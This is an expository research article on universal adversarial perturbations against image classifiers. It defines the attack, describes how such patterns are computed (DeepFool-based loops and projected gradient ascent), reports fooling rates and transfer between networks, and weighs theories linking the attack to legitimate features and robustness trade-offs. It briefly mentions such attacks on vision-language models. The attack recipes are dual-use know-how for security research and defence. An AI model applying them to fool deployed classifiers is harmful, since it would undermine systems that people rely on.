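# Do universal adversarial perturbations exploit the features a model legitimately relies on? The hypothesis and its evidence

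## What is a universal adversarial perturbation, and what would it mean for one to exploit a legitimate feature?

A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is a small, fixed pattern that makes a machine-learning model misclassify most of the inputs it is added to. Most research on UAPs concerns image classifiers, where the pattern is a faint texture that people barely notice. An attacker computes the pattern once and can then add it to any new photograph. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) reported such patterns for networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A survey, *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020), describes later UAPs for image segmentation, text and speech recognition. UAPs also work on language models that take images as input. *LAMP* (2026) reports success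 rates of about 73% against one such model, Mantis-CLIP.

One explanation for why a single pattern can fool a model on thousands of unrelated photographs is that it amplifies features the model learned because they help it label new images correctly. If so, making the model less vulnerable might also make it less accurate. But this explanation combines several claims, and some of them could be true while others are false.

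### Classifiers, norms and budgets

A computer represents an image as a list of numbers. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. An image classifier takes such a list, x, and computes one score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. The model's prediction, f(x), is the class with the highest logit.

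A perturbation δ is a second list of the same length, which the attacker adds to x number by number. Its size is measured with a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a perturbation of a given ℓ2 size can change many pixels slightly or a few pixels a lot. The budget, ε, is the largest size the attacker may use. On the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, ε = 10 in the ℓ∞ norm means that no value changes by more than 10. On a scale of 0 to 1, the same budget is 10/255. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used budgets of 10 in ℓ∞ and 2,000 in ℓ2. The average ImageNet validation image has an ℓ∞ norm of about 250 and an ℓ2 norm of about 50,000, so each budget is about 4% of the image's norm.

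### The definition

In the notation of Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, δ is a UAP for the classifier f if it meets two conditions:

‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε  and  P[ f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) ] ≥ 1 − ξ

Here x is an image drawn at random from the data, p specifies the norm, and ξ is the share of images on which the attacker tolerates failure. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead used ξ for the budget and δ for the tolerance. The probability in the second condition is the fooling rate. Nobody has fixed how high it must be, and Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) remark in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* that there is no natural cutoff between universal and not universal.

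The fooling rate compares the model's predictions with and without the UAP and ignores the true label, so an image the model already got wrong still counts as fooled if its predicted label changes. For this reason, the fooling rate does not add up to 100% with accuracy under UAP, which is the accuracy on test images after the evaluators add the strongest UAP they found.

A per-image perturbation differs only in that the attacker may choose a new δ for every x. This freedom lets much smaller perturbations succeed. Shafahi and colleagues note that on ImageNet, per-image perturbations with ε = 2 often suffice to degrade an ordinary classifier badly, whereas earlier work on UAPs used ε = 10. They also point out that a universal attack is a restricted form of the per-image attack. A model that resists every per-image perturbation within some size limit therefore resists every UAP within it. The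 reverse does not follow, since a model could in principle resist every UAP within that limit but remain vulnerable to per-image perturbations.

Both definitions above describe untargeted attacks, which succeed if the label changes at all. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a class t and wants f(x + δ) = t. The attack success rate is the share of inputs that the model then assigns to t. Park and colleagues calculate this rate over all inputs, while *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) excludes images that already belong to t. The difference hardly matters with 1,000 classes, but with ten equally common classes and an accurate model, the rate over all inputs is about 10% even without a perturbation.

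Untargeted UAPs can behave much like targeted ones. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues didn't target a particular class, yet when they mapped how a UAP changed GoogLeNet's labels, they found that images from most classes moved to a few dominant labels. They guessed that these labels occupy large regions of image space.

### Two ways to compute one

The original method collects small per-image pushes into a single pattern. It relies on DeepFool, an earlier algorithm that looks for the shortest way out of an image's current class. The attacker starts with δ = 0 and a set of sample images, and goes through them in turn:

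1. Add the current δ to the image. If the predicted label has already changed, go on to the next image.
2. If it has not, find the smallest extra push r that changes it. DeepFool treats the logits as if they were linear near the current point. Let c be the present class and k a rival, with logits z_c and z_k, and let w_k be the gradient of z_k − z_c with respect to the image. The boundary with class k then lies at a distance of |z_k − z_c| / ‖w_k‖₂. DeepFool picks the nearest rival and steps straight towards it, by |z_k − z_c| / ‖w_k‖₂² times w_k. Real logits curve, so it may need several such steps.
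3. Add r to δ. If the result exceeds the budget, project it back to the nearest pattern within the budget. For ℓ∞ this means clipping each value to between −ε and ε; for ℓ2, scaling the whole pattern down.

The attacker repeats the pass until the fooling rate on the sample reaches 1 − ξ. Shafahi and colleagues object that this loop is slow and not guaranteed to converge. It also isn't designed to find the smallest or the best UAP. Shuffling the images produces a different pattern each time. For GoogLeNet, the normalised inner product of any two such patterns was at most 0.1, where 1 would mean they pointed the same way.

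The second method, now the more common one, drops DeepFool and trains δ the way one trains a network's weights, by following gradients. The weights themselves stay frozen. The attacker solves

maximise (1/N) Σᵢ L(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ)  subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

where L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label yᵢ. At each step the attacker draws a small batch of images, averages the gradient of the loss over the batch, moves δ in the direction that raises the loss, and projects δ back into the budget. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD (strictly an ascent here, since the loss goes up). *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) gives the same recipe, with fresh random batches for cases where a good UAP needs many images. For a targeted UAP, Park and colleagues instead minimise the loss towards the class t.

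Cross-entropy, the standard loss, has no upper limit, so a pattern could raise the average loss by making the model very wrong on a single image while leaving the other images unaffected. Shafahi and colleagues capped each image's loss at a constant to prevent this. They then attacked a network with 95.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, using ε = 8. Plain gradient steps reduced its accuracy to 42.6%, while three other update rules, including PGD, reduced it to between 13% and 14%. Because the network and budget were the same throughout, these results show that reported accuracy under UAP depends as much on the attack as on the model, and a better attack can only lower it.

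### What the first experiments found

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed UAPs for six ImageNet networks from 10,000 training images and tested them on the 50,000 held-out validation images. To test whether the UAPs transfer between networks, they added each network's ℓ∞ UAP, unchanged, to the input images of the other five.

| Network attacked | Fooling rate, ℓ2 (ε = 2,000) | Fooling rate, ℓ∞ (ε = 10) | Same ℓ∞ pattern on the other five networks |
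|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |

Later methods have higher fooling rates, and *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) lists one that reaches 97.4% on VGG-16. Even with only 500 sample images, fewer than one per ImageNet class, the original method produced a perturbation that fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation set.

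On CaffeNet, random vectors of ℓ2 norm 2,000 changed only 10% of labels, against 85% for a UAP of the same size. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues traced the gap to the shape of the decision boundary, the surface in image space where the predicted class changes. For each of many validation images, they computed the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary, which is perpendicular to the boundary at that point. These perpendicular directions were concentrated in a space of few dimensions. If they had varied widely between images, no single pattern could have worked on many of them. A random vector from the space's 100 leading dimensions fooled the model on nearly 38% of new images. The boundary therefore has a similar shape near different images, and a UAP exploits this similarity. This geometric finding leaves open whether the shared directions have anything to do with telling a dog from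 a plane.

The transfer results are more suggestive, since independently trained networks presumably share what they learned from the data. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes universality as a fundamental property of adversarial examples rather than an artefact of specific architectures. But the perturbation computed for CaffeNet had a fooling rate of 93.3% on that network and only 39.9% on VGG-16, so it was partly specific to CaffeNet. Reports also conflict on whether UAPs transfer better than per-image perturbations. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) describes UAPs as more transferable, while Park and colleagues, who held the budget equal and counted only images that reached the chosen class, found that UAPs transferred much less well.

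### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Most later work takes its definition of "feature" from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). The paper considers a task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and defines a feature as any function φ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. The function could measure how furry the image is, or something we have no word for.

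- φ is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if E[ y · φ(x) ] ≥ ρ. On average, its value leans towards the correct label.
- φ is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if E[ min over δ of y · φ(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, where δ ranges over the perturbations within the budget. It still leans the right way after an attacker has done the worst to each image.
- φ is a useful, non-robust feature if it is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but fails the robust condition for every γ ≥ 0.

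Suppose a good feature φ is a weighted sum of pixel values. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget ε can shift every pixel by ε in the harmful direction, which lowers y · φ by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Because the effects add up across pixels, the drop can be large even when every weight is small. For example, suppose that ρ = 0.5, the absolute weights sum to 40 and ε = 8/255, with pixels running from 0 to 1. The average of y · φ then falls from 0.5 on clean images to about −0.75, so the feature now favours the wrong class.

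These definitions let the attacker choose a new δ for each image, whereas a UAP is a single δ applied to every image. A robustly useful feature therefore stays useful under any UAP within the same budget. For a non-robust feature, the definition alone does not determine whether a single δ can make it stop being useful.

Nakkiran (2019) argues more fundamentally, in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, that for every robust feature one can write down a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data. Every dataset would then have non-robust features, so the term would not distinguish anything. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their formal framework allows contrived features, but they base their case on an experiment in which networks trained on images whose labels matched only the adversarial perturbations learned to classify ordinary images.

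For this hypothesis, a legitimate feature is one that helps a model predict the right label on held-out data, meaning images it did not train on. People need not recognise the feature. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so, as Ilyas and colleagues observe, a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive pattern. Recognisable patterns are not always more predictive. The UAPs that Park and colleagues computed contain recognisable bird shapes and dog and cat heads, yet they carry much less signal that generalises than per-image perturbations, which look like noise. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) found the opposite case in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, where the directions that move images into a class look like stripes and other low-level texture with no clear link to that class, yet networks use them to help classify unseen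 images.

### Three claims of increasing strength

The direction claim is that UAPs lie along the input directions the model uses to classify. Jetley and colleagues based it on how class scores change as an image moves along particular directions. A precursor is the linear hypothesis of Goodfellow and colleagues. As *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) summarises it, networks behave much like linear classifiers, adversarial perturbations line up with their weight vectors, and different networks learn similar functions. If so, a perturbation that works on one image should also work on other images and other networks.

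The content claim is that a UAP itself carries features of a class, regardless of the image it is added to. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) made this claim in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*. They compared the logits for an image, for a UAP and for their sum, and concluded that "images behave like noise" to the UAP. They distinguish their view from that of Jetley and colleagues, who argue that a UAP behaves like a feature because it follows sharply curved directions of the decision boundary.

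The direction claim could be true of a UAP even if the content claim is false. Jetley and colleagues found that some directions push images out of a class, so that moving any frog picture far enough along one of them stops the network from classifying it as a frog. A UAP that does this acts on a direction the network uses to identify frogs, but it works by cancelling evidence and need not contain features of any other class.

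The cost claim is that resistance to UAPs must reduce clean accuracy. It also originates with Jetley and colleagues, who derived it from the direction claim without relying on the content claim. They wrote only that one cannot suppress a network's response to these directions and retain full accuracy. The 2021 survey by Zhang, Benz and colleagues broadens this to suggest that any gain in robustness must reduce accuracy, which would also cover methods that don't suppress the network's response to any direction.

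Even if UAPs do carry legitimate features, making a model robust to them would reduce its accuracy only if the model had no adequate substitute for those features. Ilyas and colleagues describe a small two-dimensional problem where a substitute exists. Each of two features predicts the label, and one of them is non-robust. Standard training produces an accurate classifier that relies on the non-robust feature, so an attacker can fool it. Robust training, which trains the model on worst-case perturbed inputs, makes the classifier ignore that feature and become both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. They also analyse a problem with two overlapping Gaussian distributions, where robust training does prevent the model from learning the most accurate classifier. Whether real photographs resemble the first case or the second is an empirical question.

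### The rival view: accidents of fitting

Other researchers see adversarial perturbations as accidents of how a particular network fit its training data. Nakkiran showed that such accidents exist by searching for per-image perturbations that fooled one CIFAR-10 network but not ten others. These ℓ∞ perturbations fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but transferred to a freshly trained one only 0.8% of the time, against 52.1% for ordinary PGD, and networks trained on them learned nothing about the real task. In a toy problem of telling noisy black images from noisy white ones, a simple classifier withstands changes of 0.9 to every pixel, but a network that had also memorised some wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after changes of 0.01. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from features, and that fixing the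 accidents would not remove the feature-based ones.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how many adversarial samples exploit features of the data and how many exploit bugs, meaning flaws specific to one set of weights. They attacked one network and checked whether each perturbed image also changed the outputs of four copies trained from different random starts. If the copies' outputs barely changed, they classed the sample as a bug. At small perturbation budgets, a sizeable share of successful attacks exploited bugs, while at larger budgets most used features. UAPs need comparatively large budgets, so this pattern would suggest that they exploit features, but the study tested only per-image perturbations.

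*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead attributes adversarial examples to how networks store features. It argues that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features interfere with one another, and that attacks activate many interfering features at once. This account may conflict less with the hypothesis that perturbations exploit legitimate features than it seems to. In a synthetic dataset with known features, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) found that the features a network dropped under adversarial training were exactly the non-robust ones.

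A UAP could work on most images and still be consistent with the accident view. One network's weights could have a blind spot along a direction that thousands of images share, and a pattern aimed at it would fool that network on most images without affecting other networks. Transfer between separately trained networks is harder to explain this way, and the original UAPs fooled networks they were not fitted to on 39% to 74% of images.

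## Why would a pattern that helps a model classify also fool it on most inputs?

A classifier that adds up many weak clues can be very accurate, but a single small pattern can fool it by shifting every clue in the same direction. For a linear classifier, we can calculate this effect exactly and determine when resisting such a pattern must reduce accuracy.

### A classifier attacked with its own weights

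Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has 10,000 features. Every feature equals 0.03y plus independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single feature predicts the label barely better than chance, since its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The classifier adds up all 10,000 features and predicts +1 if the total is positive.

The useful parts add up to 10,000 × 0.03 = 300, with the same sign as the label. The noise partly cancels, so its sum has a standard deviation of only √10,000 = 100. The classifier errs only when the noise is more than three standard deviations in the wrong direction. Its accuracy is therefore Φ(3) = 99.87%, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

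Now an attacker subtracts 0.06 from every feature of every input. The pattern has an ℓ2 norm of only 6, compared with about 100 for a typical input, but it lowers every total by 600. The average total for the +1 class falls from 300 to −300, and the classifier gets only 0.13% of that class right. The average for the −1 class falls from −300 to −900, which is still on the correct side. Overall accuracy drops to 50.07%.

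The classifier gives every feature a weight of 1, so its weight vector w is a list of 10,000 ones, and the attack is −0.06w. No other pattern with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 lowers the total as much, because this one moves every feature against its weight by the full budget. A random mixture of +0.06 and −0.06 typically changes the total by about 6, a hundredth as much, because the individual changes mostly cancel. The attack works for the same reason the classifier does, because the sum of many small contributions grows in proportion to the number of features when they have the same sign, but only with the square root of that number when their signs are unrelated.

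The features here are legitimate, since each of them helps on new data, and the direction claim is true by construction.

### Why the pattern favours one class

A fixed pattern shifts every total by the same amount, so it can only move inputs across the boundary in one direction. An attacker who sees each input's label can do much better by subtracting 0.06y, which pushes both classes the wrong way and leaves an accuracy of 0.13%. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) likewise notes that a single vector can fool a linear classifier on only half the data when there are two balanced classes. For the linear case, the paper therefore looks for a universal direction and counts an input as fooled if either v or −v changes its label.

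The limit is much looser with more classes. In a linear classifier with one weight vector w_k per class, adding δ changes the logit of class k by w_k · δ, whatever the input. Let t be the class whose logit increases most. Inputs already in t stay there, because t's lead over every other class can only grow, while inputs from all other classes move closer to t. With 1,000 equally common classes, a large enough δ could change 99.9% of labels. This would explain why the untargeted UAP for GoogLeNet sent images from most classes to a few dominant labels. However, the presence of several dominant labels rather than one suggests that a single linear map is too simple a model of that network.

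### Adding a feature the attacker cannot change

Suppose each input also has a coarse feature c, which equals y for 95% of inputs and −y for the rest. The classifier uses only the sign of c, and a change of 0.06 cannot flip the sign of +1 or −1, so the attacker cannot change c's contribution to the score. The score is now the sum of the weak features plus W × c, for some weight W.

For clean accuracy alone, the best weight is about 49, which follows from the odds of 19 to 1 that the coarse feature is right (ln 19 / 0.06 ≈ 49). This classifier reaches 99.95% but still relies mainly on the weak features. Raising W to 500 makes the coarse feature dominate:

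- When the coarse feature is right, the score averages 800 in the direction of the label, and the classifier is practically never wrong.
- When it is wrong, the score averages 200 in the other direction, and the classifier is right only if the noise makes up two standard deviations, which happens 2.3% of the time.

Clean accuracy is then 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.023 = 95.1%. An attacker who knows the label can reduce the average from 800 to 200, but the classifier still gets 97.7% of the inputs in the 95% group right. The attacker can make it fail on every input in the other 5%, so accuracy under attack is 0.95 × 0.977 = 92.8%.

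A universal shift does less damage. Subtracting 0.06 from every feature lowers accuracy on the +1 class to the same 92.8%, but raises it on the −1 class to almost 100%, because the shift corrects inputs whose coarse feature was wrong. The average rises to 96.4%. Every smaller shift also raises the average, so no universal pattern within the budget reduces it, though a shift of about 0.064 per feature, just over the budget, would be enough to do so. The 0.06 shift still has a fooling rate of 3.6%, because that rate counts every changed label, and about two-thirds of these changes are corrections.

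| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Under the worst universal shift | Under the worst per-input attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak features only | 99.87% | 50.1% | 0.13% |
| Weak features + 49c | 99.95% | 50.3% | 0.6% |
| Weak features + 500c | 95.1% | 95.1% (no shift lowers it) | 92.8% |
| Coarse feature only | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |

### When resistance must cost accuracy

The example is an instance of a data model from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. In that model, the coarse feature is right with probability p and each weak feature has mean ηy, where η is about 1/√d for d features. They proved a bound that holds for any classifier, linear or not. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, where δ now stands for an error rate, then its accuracy against a per-input attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η is at most δ × p/(1 − p). For p = 0.95,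 this is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

In the proof, subtracting 2ηy turns the weak features of a +1 input into those of an ordinary −1 input, so only the coarse feature still indicates the true label. To be accurate on clean data, the classifier must follow the weak features when they disagree with the coarse one, because the weak features are then nearly always right. Under attack, the same rule gives the wrong answer. More data would not help, because the conflict between accuracy on clean data and accuracy under attack comes from the distribution itself.

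Tsipras and colleagues consider attackers who adapt to each input, but their argument also yields a weaker limit for universal shifts. Subtracting 0.06 everywhere disguises the +1 class as the −1 class, and adding 0.06 does the reverse. If a classifier's error rate on clean data is δ, then under at least one of these shifts it gets at most 19δ of the disguised class right. Even if it makes no mistakes on the other class, its accuracy under that shift is at most ½ + 9.5δ, which is 59.5% for a classifier with 99% clean accuracy. Every classifier with more than 95.24% clean accuracy therefore loses accuracy under at least one of the shifts. The best classifier for clean data reaches 99.95%, so full resistance to universal shifts requires giving up at least 4.7 percentage points of clean accuracy on this data.

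Resisting the attack lowers accuracy here because the coarse feature is right only 95% of the time. If it were right 99.9% of the time, a classifier could ignore the weak features and be immune to the attack while losing only about 0.1 points of accuracy. The loss therefore depends on whether the data contain robust features that are about as accurate as the fragile ones.

Even then, standard training would not necessarily pick the robust features. Tsipras and colleagues analysed a support vector machine, a linear classifier, on their data with p up to 0.975. Training with the ordinary loss gave it more than 99% accuracy on clean inputs and less than 1% under attack. Minimising the loss on attacked inputs instead made it drop every weak feature, and its accuracy was then p on both clean and attacked inputs. The researchers note that any classifier trained on this distribution will use the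 same weak features, so an attack on one classifier will transfer to the others.

### Are real classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that real images do not force this trade-off. They call a dataset r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. On such a dataset, a classifier that gives each input the class of its nearest example is perfectly accurate and robust to any perturbation smaller than r, because the perturbed image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other.

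They then measured the ℓ∞ distances between classes in four image datasets, with pixel values from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes were 0.212 apart, while the usual attack budget is 0.031. After they removed a few duplicated or very noisy images, the smallest separation in each dataset was 3 to 36 times the usual budget. They point out that the data of Tsipras and colleagues are not r-separated, because Gaussian noise is unbounded, so examples of the two classes can lie arbitrarily close together.

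This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest difference in any single value. In the linear example, the perturbation budget is 0.06, but two inputs from opposite classes will almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one of their 10,000 features. Even among a billion such pairs, the chance of finding one closer than that is negligible. A sample from this distribution would therefore easily pass the separation test, even though the trade-off is provable there. Yang and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, which is that their theorem concerns whole distributions but they could only measure samples, so perfect accuracy on new images doesn't follow.

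The separation result shows that a robust classifier exists for the images in these datasets, but not that anyone can learn one that also works on new images. When Yang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on per-image perturbations, it classified 93% of the training images correctly under attack but only 44% of the test images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to improve generalisation, narrowed such gaps but did not close them. They conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise. But generalisation would also be poor if the robust features in photographs were less predictive than the fragile ones, so this evidence does not decide between the two explanations.

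### Training can choose the fragile solution

For some data, a robust and accurate network provably exists, but ordinary training provably fails to find it. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) study inputs that form k clusters in d dimensions in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*. Each cluster has a label, +1 or −1, and a centre of length √d, and the centres are nearly at right angles to one another. Multiplying each centre by its label and adding the results gives a vector u, and the sign of u · x matches the label of almost every input x.

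They proved that a network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent with very small steps until its loss is low, ends up accurate but vulnerable along u. Subtracting a small multiple of yu from an input changes the network's answer on nearly all new data. The perturbation's size is at most on the order of √(d/k), provided both labels have a fixed share of the clusters. The same vector works on every network this training can produce, regardless of width. As in the linear example, the sign has to match the label, so a single fixed vector fools only one of the two classes.

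A robust network for the same data gives each cluster its own neuron, which responds only to inputs from that cluster. Changing this network's answer takes a perturbation larger than √d/8, so its advantage over the fragile network grows with √k. Both networks use the same cluster centres, but the fragile one responds to all k of them at once for every input, so an attacker can change all k responses with one perturbation. In this setting, the perturbation does exploit features the fragile network legitimately relies on, but a network can classify the data accurately without being this vulnerable.

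Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, follow training step by step on similar data and show that each neuron's weights approach an average of the cluster centres with the same label. If the network instead learns to identify individual clusters, its neurons separate and it becomes robust, with almost perfect clean accuracy. They also tested this on photographs by merging the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and training one network on the two group labels and another on the original ten. When both had to tell the two groups apart, the network trained on ten labels withstood per-image attacks better.

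It is doubtful how far this explains ordinary classifiers. The proof requires the number of dimensions to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters, and no image dataset has that many dimensions for a realistic k. Finer labels also don't make a network robust in practice. The ordinary ten-class CIFAR-10 network that Yang and colleagues tested had 93.8% accuracy on clean images and 0% under per-image attack.

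### Shared curvature in deep networks

Deep networks have curved decision boundaries, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' 2017 analysis of which boundary shapes make a UAP possible first assumes that the boundary is flat near each image. Let r(x) be the shortest perturbation that takes image x to the boundary, and suppose it has length 1 for every image. If all these perturbations lie in a shared space of m dimensions, there is a universal perturbation of length at most √(em)/δ that fools a share 1 − δ of images, with e ≈ 2.718. The proof draws a random vector from the shared space and shows that it probably has a large enough component along r(x) to cross the boundary.

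For a linear classifier with L classes, m is L − 1. With ten classes and a target of 80%, the bound is about 25 times the length of the shortest per-image perturbation. In deep networks, m is usually larger than the number of classes, and the bound is too loose to explain why such small UAPs work.

They then allowed the boundary to curve. If an image is one unit from a flat boundary, moving it parallel to the boundary never reaches it. If the boundary instead bends around the image like part of a circle with radius R, moving the image in the same direction reaches the boundary after √(2R − 1) units, so a tighter bend means a shorter distance. A sideways direction in which the boundary bends like this around most images is therefore a universal perturbation.

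The theorem makes two main assumptions. A quadratic surface must describe the boundary well enough around almost every image, out to the length of the perturbation. There must also be a shared space of m dimensions in which, for almost every image, most directions have a positive curvature of at least κ. If β is the share of directions where this fails, then some vector of length at most

√(2 ln(2/δ)/m) / κ + 1/√κ

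changes the label of at least 1 − δ − β of all images. To take made-up values, κ = 0.1, m = 50 and δ = 0.1 give a length of 6.6 times the shortest per-image perturbation. Random noise needs a length of about √d times that perturbation, or 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image. Unlike the flat result, this one concerns a single vector with a fixed sign.

*On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* calls these geometric assumptions strong. Jetley and colleagues, who later used curvature to look for the directions networks use to classify, add that the boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces, so its curvature is zero or undefined at every point. Curvature must therefore refer to how the boundary bends over a longer distance.

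The experiments nonetheless support the main prediction. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 100 images to find the directions in which the boundary of LeNet, a small CIFAR-10 network, curves most on average. On validation images, the boundary also curved positively in most of these directions. Random vectors from the space spanned by these directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of validation images, at a fifth of the length that random noise would need. The original UAP algorithm did about as well but needed at least 2,000 images. Random vectors from the space of shortest perturbations, which should work best under the flat theory, did worse. UAPs from the original algorithm also pointed in strongly curved directions, although that algorithm isn't designed to find curvature.

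The curvature result explains how a small UAP can exist, but not whether the shared directions help the network classify. It even seems to be evidence against the linear account. In the linear example, the attack follows the weight vector, the direction in which the score changes fastest. The curved directions run along the boundary, so a small step in one of them barely changes the difference between the two logits. Moving along them changes the predicted class only because the boundary eventually curves into the path.

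### Perturbations read off the weights

A more direct test of the linear account is to compute the attack from a deep network's weights alone. Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *A Method for Computing Class-Wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, did this without any images or optimisation:

1. They copied the network, removed its activation functions and replaced max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch, with averaging. Without these non-linear steps, the whole copy reduces to one matrix U, with a row u_j of input weights for each class j.
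2. For each class j, they averaged the rows of all the other classes and subtracted u_j.
3. They kept only the signs and multiplied them by the budget ε.

Adding the result to an image of class j lowers that class's logit relative to the average logit of the other classes, at least in the linear copy. In the two-class example, this is the attack that subtracts 0.06y.

With ε = 10/255 on ImageNet, these perturbations had fooling rates from 34% on ResNet-50 to 52% on VGG-F, compared with 8–10% for random perturbations. They also transferred between networks. Perturbations computed from ResNet-18 changed 49% of VGG-F's labels, more than the 44% they changed on ResNet-18 itself. This would be surprising if they exploited only accidents in one network's weights.

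Gupta and colleagues also measured how much each simplification lowers the attack's success rate on VGG-16. Linearising the network around each image separately and aiming at the nearest other class gave a success rate of 99.4%. Aiming at the average of the other classes instead gave 96.2%. Replacing the network with its linear copy reduced the rate to 46.0%. The weights alone therefore account for a substantial part of the vulnerability, but the non-linear steps also matter a great deal. On MNIST, a simpler dataset of handwritten digits, the fully simplified attack still reached 87.5%.

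These rates are not comparable with the 78–94% that the original ℓ∞ UAPs achieved, because the attacker here uses 1,000 patterns instead of one and has to know the class of each image. The rates also vary widely between classes. On VGG-16, the fooling rate was below 20% for 77 classes and above 80% for 37. The same classes tended to be vulnerable in ResNet-18. A class's rate differed between the two networks by only 11 percentage points on average, which suggests that part of the vulnerability comes from the data.

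Gupta and colleagues also argue that decision boundaries are largely linear, which appears to contradict the curvature result. For an MNIST network, they collected points on the boundary between pairs of classes and fitted a flat surface to each set. The fit was very good (R² of at least 0.9) for 38 of 81 boundaries, but for none after adversarial training. The two findings are compatible if the boundary is flat in most directions and bends sharply in a few, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did find that most of the curvatures they measured were close to zero.

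Adversarial training also removed the overlap between perturbations for different images, which a single pattern relies on to fool the model on many of them. A random vector from the five leading directions of the per-image perturbations had a fooling rate of 36% in the ordinary MNIST network and 1.7% in the adversarially trained one.

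## Do networks classify with the same directions that universal perturbations attack?

The curvature results do not show whether a network also uses the shared curved directions to tell classes apart. Jetley and colleagues tested this by removing chosen directions from images and measuring how accurately the network still classified them. In the networks they examined, a fairly small set of directions was enough for most of the accuracy, and attacks lay mainly along the same directions. They inferred that a network cannot stop responding to these directions without losing accuracy. Their experiments support this for a network with fixed weights, but a network retrained without these directions can lose much less accuracy.

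### How the algorithm ranks directions

A classifier with ten classes has 45 boundaries between pairs of classes. Jetley and colleagues instead consider each class against all the others, which leaves ten. For a target class j, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Take an image that the network assigns to another class, i. Use DeepFool to move it to a nearby point x₀ on the boundary between i and j.
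2. Let D = z_j − z_i be the lead of class j over class i, which is zero on the boundary. Compute the Hessian of D at x₀, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the lead bends in every direction.
3. Do the same for every image outside class j and average the Hessians.
4. Compute the eigenvectors of the average and rank them by eigenvalue. Each eigenvector is a fixed pattern that one can add to any image, and its eigenvalue λ measures the average curvature along it.

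Along a direction parallel to the boundary, the lead has no slope at x₀, so a step of length s changes it by about ½λs². A step either way takes the image into class j if λ is positive and out of j if λ is negative. If λ is close to zero, the step has almost no effect. Because the algorithm averages over images, opposite effects cancel, and it finds only directions that bend the boundary the same way for many images.

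Strictly, each Hessian should include only directions parallel to the boundary at that point. Jetley and colleagues report that skipping this restriction makes little difference in practice.

### Moving images along one direction

Jetley and colleagues first tested whether these directions affect class scores as predicted. In Network-in-Network (NiN), a convolutional network they trained on CIFAR-10, the most positively curved direction for frogs looks like diamond-shaped striping. Adding enough of it to a picture of a deer makes the network label the picture a frog, and the starting picture hardly matters. Moving pictures of ships along the most negatively curved direction for ships makes the network assign them to other classes. Moving images even a long way along the flattest directions barely changes any class score.

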